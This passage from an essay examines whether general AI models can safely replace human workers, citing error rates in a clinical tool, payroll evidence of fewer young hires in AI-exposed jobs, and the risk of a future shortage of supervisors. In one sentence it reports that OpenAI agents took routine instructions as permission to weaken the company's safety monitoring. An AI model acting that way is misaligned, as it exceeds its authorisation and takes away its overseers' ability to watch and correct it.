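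General models can also be wrong without any sign of doubt. In the Penda trial, experts judged 4.2% of the reviewed red alerts, the tool's most urgent warnings, to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. At OpenAI, work that looked finished sometimes needed substantial correction. Boeing could make the 737 MAX's software safer by having it compare two sensors, but no equally simple check exists for a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. Agents can also go beyond their instructions. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

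General models may still handle unfamiliar cases better than older machines, but these weaknesses make it harder to justify removing people on that basis. Lifts, metros and robotaxis lost their operators after engineers had restricted the environment enough to test what could happen in it. A general model is valuable because it can work without such restrictions, but this also makes it much harder to test the range of cases it will meet.

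### Who will supervise the machines later?

Past automation may also be a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, observe that people stayed employed through earlier waves of technology because human ability is general, so a worker who lost one task could learn another. If AI is general too, it may also be able to do the new task.

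The study, which uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month up to June 2026, finds no widespread loss of jobs so far. But since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in less exposed ones. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing staff, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

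Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT was released, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject AI as the explanation for an earlier version of the findings. But the gap has kept growing since interest rates peaked, and a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR cites other research finding similar effects on young people's hiring in the US and the UK.

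One possible explanation is that AI replaces knowledge from books more easily than knowledge from experience. Employers would then keep their senior staff and need fewer juniors. This works for each employer in the short run, but today's juniors are the only source of experienced staff later.

The shortage would take years to appear. For example, a profession would have 2,500 supervisors if it trained 100 people a year who became supervisors after ten years and retired 25 years later. If it cut training places to 80 a year, the number of supervisors would stay the same for ten years, then fall by 20 a year until it reached 2,000. If an employer noticed the shortage in year 15 and restored the lost places, the first extra supervisors would arrive in year 25. Fewer supervisors may be enough if AI has become sufficiently reliable by then, but the profession has to decide how many people to train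 long before it knows whether that will happen.

This hasn't happened in the safety-critical professions with the best records. US hospitals have added radiology training places and filled nearly all of them. The payroll study's clearest examples, such as software development and customer service, have no licensing system to maintain a supply of trainees. Airlines are a closer parallel because removing the flight engineer's seat also removed junior pilots' first job in the cockpit.

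Assistance from AI may also improve people's own skills. During Korom and colleagues' study of AI Consult, the share of visits in which a clinician's first attempt triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. The clinicians had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out, whereas the Polish endoscopists may have lost skills. A tool that makes decisions for trainees gives them less practice than one that comments on decisions they have already made, and it gives employers less reason to hire them.
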